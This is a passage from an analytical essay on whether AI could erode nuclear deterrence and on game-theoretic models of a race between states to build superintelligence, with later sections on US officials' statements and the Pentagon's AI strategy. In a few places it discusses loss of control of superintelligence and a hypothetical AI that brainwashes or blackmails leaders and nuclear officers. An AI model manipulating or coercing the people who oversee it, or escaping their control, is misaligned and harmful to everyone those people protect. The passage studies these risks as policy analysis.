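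One way to find submarines is to detect the slight disturbance that their metal hulls cause in the Earth's magnetic field. Superconducting sensors are extremely good at this, but they need intense cooling. Pruet and colleagues say that AI shows promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, although nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. A hull's magnetic field weakens with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times as sensitive has only ten times the range. If today's range were 1 kilometre (an invented figure), it would take about 3 million sensors to watch a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres, roughly the size of the United States. With ten times the range, it would take about 32,000. A rich country could perhaps build that many, but its rival would probably notice and start tampering with them or laying decoys.

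Truck-mounted launchers are easier to detect than submarines, but they also move. In the half-hour before an intercontinental missile arrived, a launcher driving at 50 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 25 kilometres, an area of almost 2,000 square kilometres. If one warhead destroyed any launcher within 5 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 25 warheads to be sure of hitting a single launcher. If the attacker could track the launcher and redirect the warhead until six minutes before impact, one warhead would be enough. AI could make this tracking much easier by analysing images faster, provided satellites or drones kept the launcher in view.

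Fearon expects states to respond with more decoys, better hiding places and random movements. No AI could predict a patrol route that a submarine captain had chosen by rolling dice. A colleague of Fearon's suggested stationing missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces could not follow. Fearon also draws on Edward Geist's argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining the data from all the sensors may be too hard for any computer. Mathematical results about computational difficulty usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, so they may not rule out a good approximation, though even a good approximation would miss some launchers.

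### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Consider an attack on a rival with 200 launchers. If the attacker destroys each one with probability $p$, and the result at one launcher has no bearing on the others, the chance that none survives is

$$P(\text{no survivors}) = p^{200}$$

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2 | 13% |
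| 0.999 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 0.9999 | 0.02 | 98% |

Destroying 99 of every 100 launchers would be extremely difficult, and a strike that did so would probably still fail to disarm an enemy with 200. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all 200, the attacker would need a miss rate of no more than about one in 20,000.

Failures are not independent. A faulty software update could send many missiles off course at once. A new type of decoy could fool every sensor that used the same recognition program, and a leaked warning could give the enemy time to launch everything.

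Linked failures can make total success either more or less likely. An attack might have a 99 per cent chance of destroying all 200 launchers and a 1 per cent chance of destroying none. Each launcher would still have a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, but if the failures were independent, the chance of destroying all 200 would be only 13 per cent. The simple calculation could therefore be badly wrong in either direction, depending on how the failures are linked.

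A leader could not verify any of these figures beforehand. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a missile fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. To find a flaw that could ruin the whole attack, they would have to rehearse the attack many times against the enemy's real defences. Fearon points out that such a strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right and that nobody can test it realistically. AI could run millions of simulations, but they would all depend on the same guesses about the enemy's decoys and secret orders.

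Some leaders might gamble on a four-in-five chance of success, but the consequences of failure depend on which launcher survives. A single submarine with 16 missiles, each carrying four warheads, could destroy dozens of targets. Fearon doubts many leaders would ever expect to gain enough to justify such a gamble. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike.

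### Missile defence

The same arithmetic applies to missile defence. If a defence stops each of 200 incoming warheads with probability 0.99, there is still an 87 per cent chance that at least one gets through. The other side can make interception harder with decoys or hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears US missile defences. Fearon adds that a state could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

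Fearon considers a disarming strike and a near-perfect defence separately, but an imperfect strike and an imperfect defence could work together. Suppose each of the 200 launchers holds one missile with one warhead. If the strike destroys each launcher with probability 0.99, and the defence stops 90 per cent of the surviving warheads, each warhead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching its target. The chance that none gets through is then 82 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the strike alone and practically zero for the defence alone. A defence that could not stop a full attack can therefore still threaten a rival's deterrent, because it might stop the warheads that survived a first strike.

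Fearon acknowledges that countermeasures bring their own dangers. Crews could program missiles before launch so that nobody could hack them in flight, but then nobody could redirect them either. If states hid bombs in each other's cities, an accident or a theft could start a war. An AI race could therefore make the world more dangerous even if no state lost its ability to retaliate.

### Cyberattacks on command systems

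An attacker could also try to stop anyone from firing the weapons, without attacking the weapons themselves. Fearon proposes isolating nuclear command systems more strictly from outside networks and protecting the remaining radio links with strong encryption and printed code tables. Isolation makes an attack harder but not impossible. Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, is thought to have reached isolated computers on USB drives.

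His better argument is that the effects would probably be temporary. The country could retaliate once technicians restored communications, so the attacker would first have to destroy its weapons or overthrow its government. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation anyway. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister telling its commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government, and the Soviet Union built the Perimeter system for the same situation.

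Fearon has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders and nuclear officers, though he considers mass mind control fanciful. He compares some of the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If people can assume superintelligence has any power that physics permits, no countermeasure will be enough.

Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People wondering whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, they suggest, may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair objection to Fearon's most confident statements, such as his conclusion that AI "will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution". But it gives no reason to expect that an unimagined method exists. Every method proposed so far requires either a great deal of hardware or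 an extraordinary ability to manipulate people.

### How long a lead would last

The leader would have to stay ahead long enough to use its advantage. Soviet spies obtained key information from the Manhattan Project, and Katzke and Futerman think a capable state could steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Stricter security might discourage talented people from joining the project. It would also tend to concentrate the work in a few places, making it easier to destroy in a single attack.

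Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that the benefits of winning may be smaller than advocates of racing believe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues cite the paper for the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The two papers are not independent, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are also Rendall's co-authors.

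Rivals may not need spies to get a model close to the leader's. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI put the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, about four months behind the most capable models overall. The gap may be wider in a military race, because companies currently sell access to their models and publish some of their research, and a government that kept its best system secret would be harder to follow. A rival would also need chips to run a copied model, so a state with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only about a tenth as many copies.

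Compounding growth is the best reason to think that even a four-month lead could be decisive. At the tenfold monthly gain imagined earlier, four months would produce a ten-thousandfold gap. But theft could erase that gap overnight, however fast the leader was improving.

The leader would also have only four months to turn better AI into working weapons before its rival's AI matched what the leader had at the start. In the hypothetical weapon programme used earlier, even the fastest case took more than two and a half years. The leader would have to field the sensors and interceptors needed to disarm a nuclear power much sooner than that. Cyberattacks need no factories and could be ready in time, but their effects are the easiest to reverse. A lead of a few months would therefore probably not be enough, unless superintelligence made physical production extremely fast or the leader could stop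 its rival from catching up.

### Preventive war and mistaken beliefs

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leading state: if rivals can steal its work, its lead will not last, but if they cannot, they may attack the project before it succeeds. This would be a preventive attack, meant to weaken a rival before it becomes too strong. A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes the enemy is about to strike.

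Fearon's 1995 paper explains why a shift in power can lead to war even if both sides understand it perfectly. The rising state may promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody could make it keep the promise. Imagine a state that now holds half of everything it disputes with a rival, and believes with probability $q$ that the rival will soon have superintelligence and leave it only a tenth. A war today would give it half on average, but would cost it the equivalent of 0.2, leaving 0.3. The state does better by fighting if

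$$0.3 > 0.5(1-q) + 0.1q$$

which is true whenever $q$ is greater than 0.5. What matters here is what the state believes, not whether the rival is really close to superintelligence. The cost of war matters just as much. If a nuclear war would cost the state 0.45, fighting would leave it only 0.05, and it would do better to wait even if it were certain of the rival's success. The danger is that leaders will convince themselves that a limited strike would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman think that a rival might take this view of an attack using cyber operations, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons.

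Pruet and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about timing. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, a trailing state has little reason to attack, because it can live with the result. It has a much stronger reason if it expects a sudden and decisive jump, which would make even a small lead valuable.

In another chapter of the RAND volume, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than how close anyone really is to AGI. Mistakes are likely, because measurements of AI's capabilities are imprecise and often wrong, as Rendall and colleagues note. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already hacked its systems. In a crisis, a government that wrongly believed its rival could destroy its missiles might fire them first.

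In the RAND volume, Sarah Kreps sees a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives as the main danger, and thinks that faster and more open development could shorten that period. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, considers speed a danger. The superpowers took many years to develop the ideas and contacts that made nuclear deterrence fairly stable, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. Openness would help correct mistaken beliefs, but a state that expected a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to hide its progress.

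There are also good reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Rendall and colleagues point out that superintelligence is still only theoretical, and that policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. It is hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify a war, especially since there is no obvious point at which to attack. The researcher also argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

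Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back even though China did not yet have a bomb to retaliate with. An attack on either country's AI programme today would be far riskier. China might also have little reason to stop an American project if it expected to copy the results. Mueller suggests that China could let the United States reach AGI first and then try to make better use of the technology.

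Rendall and colleagues still think that a government might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan is the most obvious place for such fears to cause a war, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory. Mueller adds that if the United States and China fought over Taiwan for any other reason, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces.

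## Why a state might accept a risk of catastrophe

A government could try to finish its own AI project before a rival does, instead of attacking the rival's. It could rationally choose to do this even if the winner might lose control of what it builds.

A state that wins the race without losing control of its AI keeps most of the gain. If it loses control, everyone suffers, but its government may count only the harm to its own citizens. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population, so a US government that cared only about them would ignore 96 per cent of the deaths in a disaster that killed everyone. A state that held back would also give up its chance of winning while still facing much of the risk, because its rival could cause the same disaster.

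Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. It therefore races, because racing carries the smaller risk of catastrophe.

The example leaves out war, although Katzke and Futerman argue in the same paper that a race could provoke one. If the American project also carried an independent 12 per cent chance of an equally ruinous war, the total risk of racing would be $1 - 0.90\times0.88$, or about 21 per cent, and holding back would be slightly safer.

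Hendrycks and colleagues expect officials to accept high risks for similar reasons. They cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think that officials who could not bear to fall behind might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control". If several powers did this, they write, the result would be "global Russian roulette". The overall risk would grow with each power that took part, though by less if the first success ended the race. The slogan is only an analogy and does not show that any government has accepted such odds for AI.

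### Cutting safety to stay ahead

A race can also increase the risk itself, because precautions take time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Each team has a fixed capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum $\mu$. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

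Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1-e$, where $e$ is its enmity towards the rival. At $e=0$ the team does not mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, enmity is 1, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the follower can win by choosing anything below 0.3. This would give it almost a 30 per cent chance of success, which is better than the 0 it gets from losing. The leader therefore has to go down to 0.2, where the follower could only draw level by dropping every precaution. The risk of disaster is then 80 per cent, even though the same team was always going to win. In general, a leader that is ahead by $\Delta$ chooses

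$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Lower enmity helps because the follower has less to gain by overtaking. At $e=0.5$, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.4.

More surprisingly, the race can become more dangerous when the teams know more. The table uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with $\mu=2$, which means that capability can affect a team's score up to twice as much as its precautions can.

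| Risk of disaster | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. Neither pressure exists if teams don't know how capable any team is, including their own.

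This seems to conflict with the hope that openness would calm rivals by correcting their mistaken beliefs. But secrecy between states would not recreate the safest case, because each state would still know a good deal about its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 effectively lacked that knowledge, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. That is less true now that developers can measure their models' progress from month to month. Openness is also sometimes safer than secrecy. With two teams, $\mu=1$ and $e=0.5$, the risk is 42 per cent if everyone's capability is public and 56 per cent if each team knows only its own.

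### Four possible worlds

Governments may have only two options, racing or pausing, rather than a range of safety levels. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for two states and argues that pausing can be in a state's own interest. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

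Their model has four variables:

- The capability gap, $\Delta$, is the distance between the leader and the laggard. It is 0 for equal states.
- The winner's advantage, $W$, runs from 0 to 1. A state that loses safely gets $1-W$, so at $W=1$ the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, $C$, is the harm to each state from a catastrophe, as a multiple of the value of a safe win.
- Uncertainty, $\sigma$, determines how often the weaker state wins. If $\sigma$ is close to 0, even a small lead guarantees victory.

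A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, which means a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, but it also improves its chance of winning. If a state's own safety level is $s$ and its rival's is $s'$, its expected payoff is

$$P(\text{win})\,[s-(1-s)C]+P(\text{lose})\,[s'(1-W)-(1-s')C]$$

The 15 per cent is a judgement that Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of experts. In Katja Grace's survey, 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes such as extinction or permanent loss of control. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31 per cent. The survey questions were about advanced AI in general, but in the model all of the risk comes from racing rather than from development at a slower pace.

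A pause in this model is also not a complete halt. If both states pause, one of them still wins in the end, but safely.

An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing its own choice alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Roussel and colleagues describe four "worlds", which differ in the outcomes that are stable:

- In Safe Harmony, catastrophe is so costly that both states pause.
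- In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than the catastrophe.
- In Trust, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, so each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because this is its best chance to overtake.

For two equal states, their formulas give these boundaries:

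| Winner's advantage ($W$) | Uncertainty ($\sigma$) | Only racing is stable if $C$ is below | Only pausing is stable if $C$ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two boundaries, the states are in the Trust world. Uncertainty favours pausing because it makes racing less effective. A state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82 per cent of the time at $\sigma=0.1$, but only 68 per cent at $\sigma=0.2$. Roussel and colleagues describe $\sigma$ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but their formulas always produce a winner, so $\sigma$ is better understood as how much luck affects who wins.

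Subversion, in which the laggard races while the leader pauses, occurs when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose $W=1$, $\sigma=0.1$, and the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. If only the laggard races, its chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent. For $C$ between about 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard prefers to race and the leader still prefers to pause.

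Roussel and colleagues present the possibility of a catastrophe far worse than defeat as an advance on Armstrong's model. But that model can already represent it, because multiplying every payoff by the same positive number and adding a constant does not change any choice. The two scales are related by

$$e=\frac{W}{1+C}$$

so $W=1$ and $C=9$ is the same as an enmity of 0.1. The real difference is the all-or-nothing choice. Armstrong's leader can give up a little safety in response to a close rival, but a state in the newer model has to accept the full 15 per cent risk or none.

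### An illustration with two states

The following example uses invented numbers. Two equal states each choose whether to pause or race. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe $-C$. If both pause, there is no risk and each has an even chance of winning, so each expects 0.5. If only one races, it wins unless a catastrophe happens, which has a probability of 15 per cent. If both race, the risk is 25 per cent and each is equally likely to win. One state's expected payoffs are then:

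| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | $0.5$ | $-0.15C$ |
| State races | $0.85-0.15C$ | $0.375-0.25C$ |

Mutual pausing is stable if a state would not gain by racing alone:

$$0.5\ge 0.85-0.15C \quad\Rightarrow\quad C\ge 2.33$$

Mutual racing is stable if a state would not gain by pausing alone:

$$0.375-0.25C\ge -0.15C \quad\Rightarrow\quad C\le 3.75$$

If $C$ is below 2.33, both states race, whatever each expects the other to do. If $C$ is above 3.75, both pause. Between those values, both racing and both pausing are stable outcomes. At $C=3$, each state's expected payoff is 0.5 if both pause and $-0.375$ if both race, but if both are racing, neither can do better by pausing alone.

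The upper limit exists only because the second racer adds risk. If the risk stayed at 15 per cent when both raced, a state whose rival was racing would face the same catastrophe whether it joined in or not. Joining would give it an even chance of winning if no catastrophe happened, at no extra cost. Mutual racing would then be stable even if a catastrophe were a million times worse than a win was good. Small changes in the added risk make a large difference:

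| Risk if both race | Mutual racing is stable if $C$ is |
|---|---|
| 15% | any value |
| 16% | at most 42 |
| 20% | at most 8 |
| 25% | at most 3.75 |
| 30% | at most 2.33 |

There are good arguments on both sides about whether a second racer would add risk. Each racer might cut more precautions because the other was close, as in Armstrong's model. The loser might also continue its project and later lose control of its own system. But the first superintelligence might be able to stop every later one, in which case only the winner's precautions would matter.

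In the model of Roussel and colleagues, only the winner's safety level counts. A second racer still adds some risk, because a state that pauses instead might win, and would then do so safely. For equal states at $\sigma=0.1$, the risk of catastrophe is 12 per cent if one state races and 15 per cent if two do.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), assumes that one country's acceleration creates all of the risk. In its model, a country that expects its rival to accelerate always wants to accelerate too. The report acknowledges that the game would change if a second country's acceleration increased the risk. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND (Root, 2026), adds dangers that accumulate and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

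### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. The race in the illustration is a prisoner's dilemma when $C$ is below 2.33. Promises of restraint would not prevent the race in that case, because a state would still race even if it believed its rival's promise.

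Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects restraint from the other. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability $t$ should hold back too if

$$10t\ge 2t+(1-t)$$

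This is true whenever $t$ is at least 1/9, or about 11 per cent. They conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

That conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 10. In the illustration above, a state would need to be 83 per cent confident in its rival at $C=2.5$, 43 per cent at $C=3$ and 12.5 per cent at $C=3.5$. A race can therefore be a trust dilemma and still require more confidence than hostile governments usually have in each other.

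The two sides also disagree about what would happen after a pause. Katzke and Futerman assume that states mainly want to survive, so mutual restraint, which leaves neither state dominant, is about as good for each as winning. In the illustration, a pause only delays the contest, and each state still has an even chance of losing it. If mutual restraint were worth 0.85 or more instead of 0.5, racing while the other state held back would never be better than holding back too, even at $C=0$. So a state that races only out of fear is in a trust dilemma, but one that also wants to dominate may be in a prisoner's dilemma.

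Abraham and colleagues allow for both cases. If getting there first is worth $A$, coming second is worth $B$, and a cautious country beats an accelerating one with probability $x$, the race is a prisoner's dilemma when

$$(0.5-x)(A-B)>c$$

where $c$ is the shared cost of acceleration. With $A=1$, $B=0$ and $x=0.1$, the cost must exceed 0.4 before mutual caution becomes stable.

Hunter Ash, quoted in the online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, defends racing to build superintelligence by contrasting it with nuclear weapons. A state can own nuclear weapons without using them, and retaliate if attacked, but Ash argues that building superintelligence and using it are the same act. A state that kept its promise not to build one could therefore not retaliate against a rival that secretly broke the promise. Ash thinks mutual restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is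 "well north of 50%".

The essay answers with a simple formula. If winning is worth $W$ more than the present situation and doom is worth $D$ less, a state whose rival has stopped does better to stop as well if the probability of doom is at least

$$\frac{W}{W+D}$$

Ash's threshold of 50 per cent would be right if doom were exactly as bad as winning is good. If doom were nine times as bad, the threshold would be 10 per cent, and if it were 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose the race.

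But the fear of losing matters a lot once a state is unsure of its rival. With the essay's payoffs, a 15 per cent chance of doom, and doom nine times as bad as winning is good, a state would need to be 63 per cent confident that its rival had stopped before stopping became its own better choice. If losing were three times as bad as winning is good, rather than equally bad, the state would need to be 77 per cent confident. Ash is therefore wrong about the threshold but right that secret defection is the main danger.

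### How well real states fit these models

All these models treat a state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues admit that a US president faces elections every four years and may discount later dangers. Leaders may also gain more from winning than their country does. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people in control of a superintelligence would have overwhelming power at home, which would make a coup much easier. One commenter on the essay adds that a leader might hope to use a superintelligence to escape ageing. A catastrophe would kill leaders too, but older leaders would lose fewer years of life.

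The models also assume that governments know the odds and agree on them. Suppose the true risk of racing alone is 15 per cent and $C$ is 3. In the illustration, a state whose rival has paused would also pause as long as it estimated the risk at 12.5 per cent or more. If one government estimates 5 per cent and the other 25 per cent, their average is correct, but the first will still race. The more optimistic government therefore determines the risk to both, and a careful estimate by the other gives little protection.

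Nobody knows how to measure $C$, although almost every result depends on it. Losing control could mean anything from a costly accident to human extinction. Some people would call extinction infinitely bad, which implies that no gain could justify even the tiniest risk of it. Governments don't act that way about nuclear weapons or dangerous viruses. At the other extreme, a government that thought defeat was as bad as extinction would have a $C$ of 0 in the illustration and would always race.

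Real states can also choose more than once. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in which a country that rushes can expect its rival to rush from then on. This threat deters rushing best while the finish still seems far off and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. It is much weaker near the end, because a country that expects to win in the next round has little reason to fear later punishment.

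A third option, which could help at any stage, is to let states continue with more precautions. Roussel and colleagues suggest this and think it might be rational in a narrow range of cases. They expect additional competitors to make a pause harder to sustain.

### The atomic bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could destroy the world by heating the air enough for its nitrogen nuclei to fuse. If fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theoretical division at Los Alamos, soon found that this was extremely unlikely. In the Scientific American interview *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he said it had never occurred to him that the 1945 test would set the atmosphere on fire.

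Los Alamos physicists set out the calculation in full in a 1946 report, a year after the test. They compared the energy fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. They concluded that no self-propagating reaction was likely, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The safety margin shrank at very high temperatures, but only bombs far larger than any then planned could have produced such temperatures.

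Hendrycks and colleagues use this episode to argue for a very low tolerance of risk. In their account, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. They want the world to keep the risk from AI close to that figure.

The evidence for the figure is weak. The figure comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly* by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on an interview with Compton many years after the event. Later accounts of her article disagree. Nautilus reports that Compton would go ahead only if the chance was below three in a million. Scientific American reports that he approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. The second number is nine times smaller, and it is an estimate of the risk rather than the most he would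 accept. The 1946 report supports neither number, because it compared energy gains and losses and did not calculate a probability.

Hendrycks and colleagues also place the exchange after the defeat of Nazi Germany, though historians usually date it to 1942. Buck quoted Compton as saying that it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, which makes sense only if Germany could still have won. This remark is better evidence of Compton's attitude than the number is, and it expresses the opposite preference to the slogan "Better dead than Red".

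A limit of three in a million would imply an extraordinary aversion to catastrophe. In the two-state illustration, a state that could race alone at risk $r$ would refuse if

$$C\ge\frac{0.5}{r}-1$$

For a state to refuse at a 15 per cent risk, a catastrophe would have to be 2.33 times as bad as a safe win is good. At a risk of three in a million, it would have to be about 167,000 times as bad.

The Manhattan Project's physicists could calculate whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere because they understood how nuclei react and how hot gas loses energy. There is no comparable theory of how an AI that designs its own successors would behave, so a government that adopted Compton's limit would have no reliable way to tell whether a project met it.

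## Whether governments and companies act as the race argument predicts

Models of a race show what governments would do if they held certain beliefs. If real governments hold those beliefs, they should be funding a crash programme to build superintelligence, keeping the research secret and denying advanced chips to their rivals. AI companies should be refusing to stop while a competitor is close behind.

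Much of what people call the AI race is a contest to deploy existing AI. An air force that wants autonomous drones before China has them is racing, even if none of its generals believes in superintelligence. But the loser of that contest can usually buy better drones later. The race argument depends on governments believing that whoever builds superintelligence first wins for good. The press often blurs this difference. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, for instance, describes the United States and China as "locked in an AI arms race", though part of the article is about Pentagon staff using chatbots to save time.

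### What American leaders say

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the clearest official call for a race to build more powerful AI. In November 2024 it proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission wanted multi-year government contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had "threadbare evidence" for such a race (Lovely, 2024, *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*).

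The commission can't spend money or give orders, and Congress has not publicly funded a programme of this kind. A year later, in the order creating the Genesis Mission, Trump compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project (Common Dreams 2026, an opinion piece critical of Trump). But Genesis applies AI to science and does not aim to build AGI, and its director has complained that it has too little money.

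On 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead, and that critics were warning of dangers that would never happen. The next day he said the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. In another interview that month, he said Americans would always have something to stop a dangerous robot, according to El Destape's *Un senador de Texas habló sobre los peligros de la IA*.

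These statements don't quite match the race argument, which predicts that leaders will knowingly risk catastrophe in order to win. Trump denies that the risk is large. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported in August that he had not explained what he wanted to achieve with AI. Doubting the risk may lead to the same result as knowingly accepting it, but good evidence of danger could change the mind of a leader who doubts it. Such evidence would have less effect on a leader who already knew the odds and thought defeat was worse.

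Senator Ted Cruz of Texas came closer to accepting the gamble. On his podcast *Verdict*, he asked Elon Musk about the risk of "killer robots annihilating humanity", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Musk put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent within a decade. Cruz replied that if there were going to be killer robots, he would "rather they be American killer robots than Chinese". This quotation comes from an automated transcript of episode 214 in PolitiQuote's *Ted Cruz*. Creepy Catalog's *Ted Cruz Went on ‘The View’* dates the interview to March 2025.

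The joke confuses weapons that obey their owners with machines that nobody controls. An American senator would prefer obedient weapons to be American, but the origin of uncontrolled machines would not matter if they were wiping out humanity. Cruz argued more seriously in September 2026 that China was setting no safety limits and was only about six months behind, so if Washington shut down its AI industry, China would soon catch up and take a large lead. This is a reasonable objection to stopping alone for a long time, but a much weaker one to precautions that take a few weeks or to a pause that China also observes.

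The remarks El Destape quotes do not go as far as its opening claim that Cruz would prefer humanity's end to come from American robots. His work in Congress is also more cautious than the joke. The same month, he said he was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican John Thune on a bill about catastrophic biological and nuclear risks from AI (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*).

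### What the Pentagon orders and buys

Orders are better evidence than interviews because officials have to carry them out. In the "AI-first" strategy of the Department of War (2026), dated 9 January, Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He ordered officials to get the newest AI models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. He also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law, and he listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". The strategy requires new AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" of the product.

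Hegseth was thus willing to trade some safety for speed, as the race argument predicts. But the strategy doesn't mention extinction or permanent loss of control, and by "imperfect alignment" he probably meant models that give wrong answers or don't follow instructions reliably. Its seven main projects include new tactics for AI-enabled forces, battle-management agents, better simulations and chatbots for office work, and none is an attempt to build a superintelligence. The 30-day rule depends on private companies developing the models and releasing them to the public first. A classified annex covers further projects, which could include a more ambitious one.

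The Pentagon has also weakened its ability to check what it adopts. According to War on the Rocks, Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025, and the office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. No part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI on the scale it needs. The Nation (2026) argues that officials are using competition with China to justify removing almost all the usual controls on new technology. But the race may not be the only cause. The administration was shrinking much of the federal workforce when Hegseth made the cuts, eight months before the AI strategy.

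After the September calls for a slowdown, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink told Politico that winning the AI race was probably among the country's most important military and economic tasks, and that the United States must not lose, as Népszava reported in Hungarian. The Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal replied that a runaway AI could harm the Pentagon as easily as any other organisation.

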